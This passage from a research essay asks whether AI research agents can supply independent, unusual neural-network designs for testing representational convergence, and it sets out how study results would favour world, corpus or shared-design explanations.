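A deeper limit is that two networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with similar representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) show this in *Not all solutions are created equal*, using networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. Networks that are robust to noise in their weights have much less freedom to vary in this way. The proposed study could therefore also match models on robustness, but requiring every model to be robust might itself make them more alike.

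I would put more trust in a trend than in either kind of matching alone.

Researchers could track each unusual design's performance and its similarity to conventional models as they tune it. If the similarity keeps rising for as long as performance improves, the design probably differed at first because it was performing poorly. If its performance catches up while the similarity levels off, it has probably reached a different solution. Agreement between repeated runs of the same design would support this second interpretation, as long as the runs no longer resembled their untrained state, because untrained networks can also agree with one another.

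### Could AI systems be the independent designers?

AI systems now design architectures and run the experiments themselves, so they could supply unusual designs with little human effort. But they learned from the same literature as human researchers, and many consult it as they work.

ASI-Arch, the system behind Xu and colleagues' 1,773 models, draws on a library distilled from about 100 papers. It designs forms of linear attention, a variant of the transformer's attention that uses less compute and has a fixed-size memory. A language model traced 51.7% of the system's design ideas to the library and 38.2% to its earlier experiments, and classed 10.1% as original. Among the best 105 designs, only 6.6% of the ideas were classed as original. These designs also relied mainly on proven components such as gating and convolutions. The library partly explains the result, but removing it wouldn't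 remove what the system's own language model had learned from papers in training.

Liu and colleagues tried to broaden the search by giving 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as Bayesian filtering and dynamical systems. The best design from these copies scored 1.04, compared with 0.54 for a team without the backgrounds, on a scale where the baseline scores 0. The backgrounds also led to a wider range of mechanisms. However, each score comes from a single search, and every candidate was a modification of the same published network. Liu and colleagues also rejected any candidate whose training steps took at least 1.2 times as long as the baseline's. This rule builds the hardware lottery into the search by excluding designs that run slowly on the available hardware.

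Evidence from other sciences also points to narrow exploration. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, collected 219,655 ideas from AI agents and measured the average distance between ideas in the same research area. It was 0.554 for the agents and 0.599 for human papers. Using different language models raised the agents' average only to 0.570.

A shared writing style could make the agents' ideas look more alike than they are. But a distinctive AI style should also have moved the ideas away from the papers the agents started from, and the ideas stayed closer to those papers (a distance of 0.322) than later human papers that cited them did (0.410). Most of the language models were small, so newer systems may produce a wider range of ideas, although GPT-5.4, the strongest of the five, fell furthest short of the human papers' breadth.

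AI agents do differ from people in their methods. *IdeaTaste* (2026) reports that agents matched the problems and motivations in human papers many times more often than they matched the approaches and research plans. Their different methods may help with unusual architectures, but the agents would still share researchers' aims, which are one of the two causes of sociological bias that Huh and colleagues proposed.

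The range of ideas also depends on how people set up the agents and train the models. Audran-Reiss and colleagues found that one agent program chose boosted decision trees or convolutional networks for 70% of its first drafts. Another program, using the same language model, spread 68% of its drafts over four model families. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), training raised a small model's coverage of seven research paradigms from 0.738 to 0.943, where 1 presumably means an even spread. But both studies measured variety using categories that people already recognize, so an agent could score well without proposing anything outside current practice.

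For now, it makes more sense to treat AI systems as another group of designers trained in the same tradition than as an independent group. They could be more useful for tuning, since they could run hundreds of trials on each unusual design, more than any human team would have time for. Researchers would still have to check the work. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents based on GPT-5, a 2025 model, received the central idea of a proven method for each of five tasks but still fell short of the published results, mainly because they executed the ideas poorly. Newer agents are more capable, but the tuning problem would return if they implemented familiar designs better than unusual ones.

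### What would the results mean?

The estimates would support different explanations depending on which of them were large.

| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Capable models are similar even when they share neither corpus nor design choices (high μ) | World |
| Similarity depends mostly on sharing a corpus, whatever the designs (high δ) | Corpus |
| Similarity depends mostly on sharing design choices, even among well-tuned models that perform equally well (high γ) | Shared choices |
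| Models are similar mainly when they share both (high λ) | Corpus and shared choices together |
| Few unusual designs work, or the answer changes with the probe set or similarity measure | None |

A high μ would not be conclusive, because it includes the effect of anything that all 288 models share. For example, every design might run on digital chips, and people built both sensors. The artificial worlds provide a check. If models of the same artificial world agree and models of different ones don't, even with identical designs and the same way of selecting data, the world must cause much of that agreement. The case for the world explanation would be strongest if the camera and echo models also agreed.

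The four corpora would help to separate two possible causes of a high δ. If camera models trained on chosen scenes differ from camera models trained on random scenes, human selection matters. If the main difference is between camera and echo models, the sensors matter more, and some of that difference would come from information that one sensor can't record.

A high γ would show that shared choices can make models alike, but not how much they have done so in practice. To measure that, researchers would have to return to the difference between ordinary designs and the wider range. If designs in the wider range were just as similar to one another as ordinary ones, the bias would be close to zero for that range, even if particular choices had large effects. A low γ would be informative only if the unusual designs were really unusual, because twelve variations on the transformer could easily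 produce a low γ.
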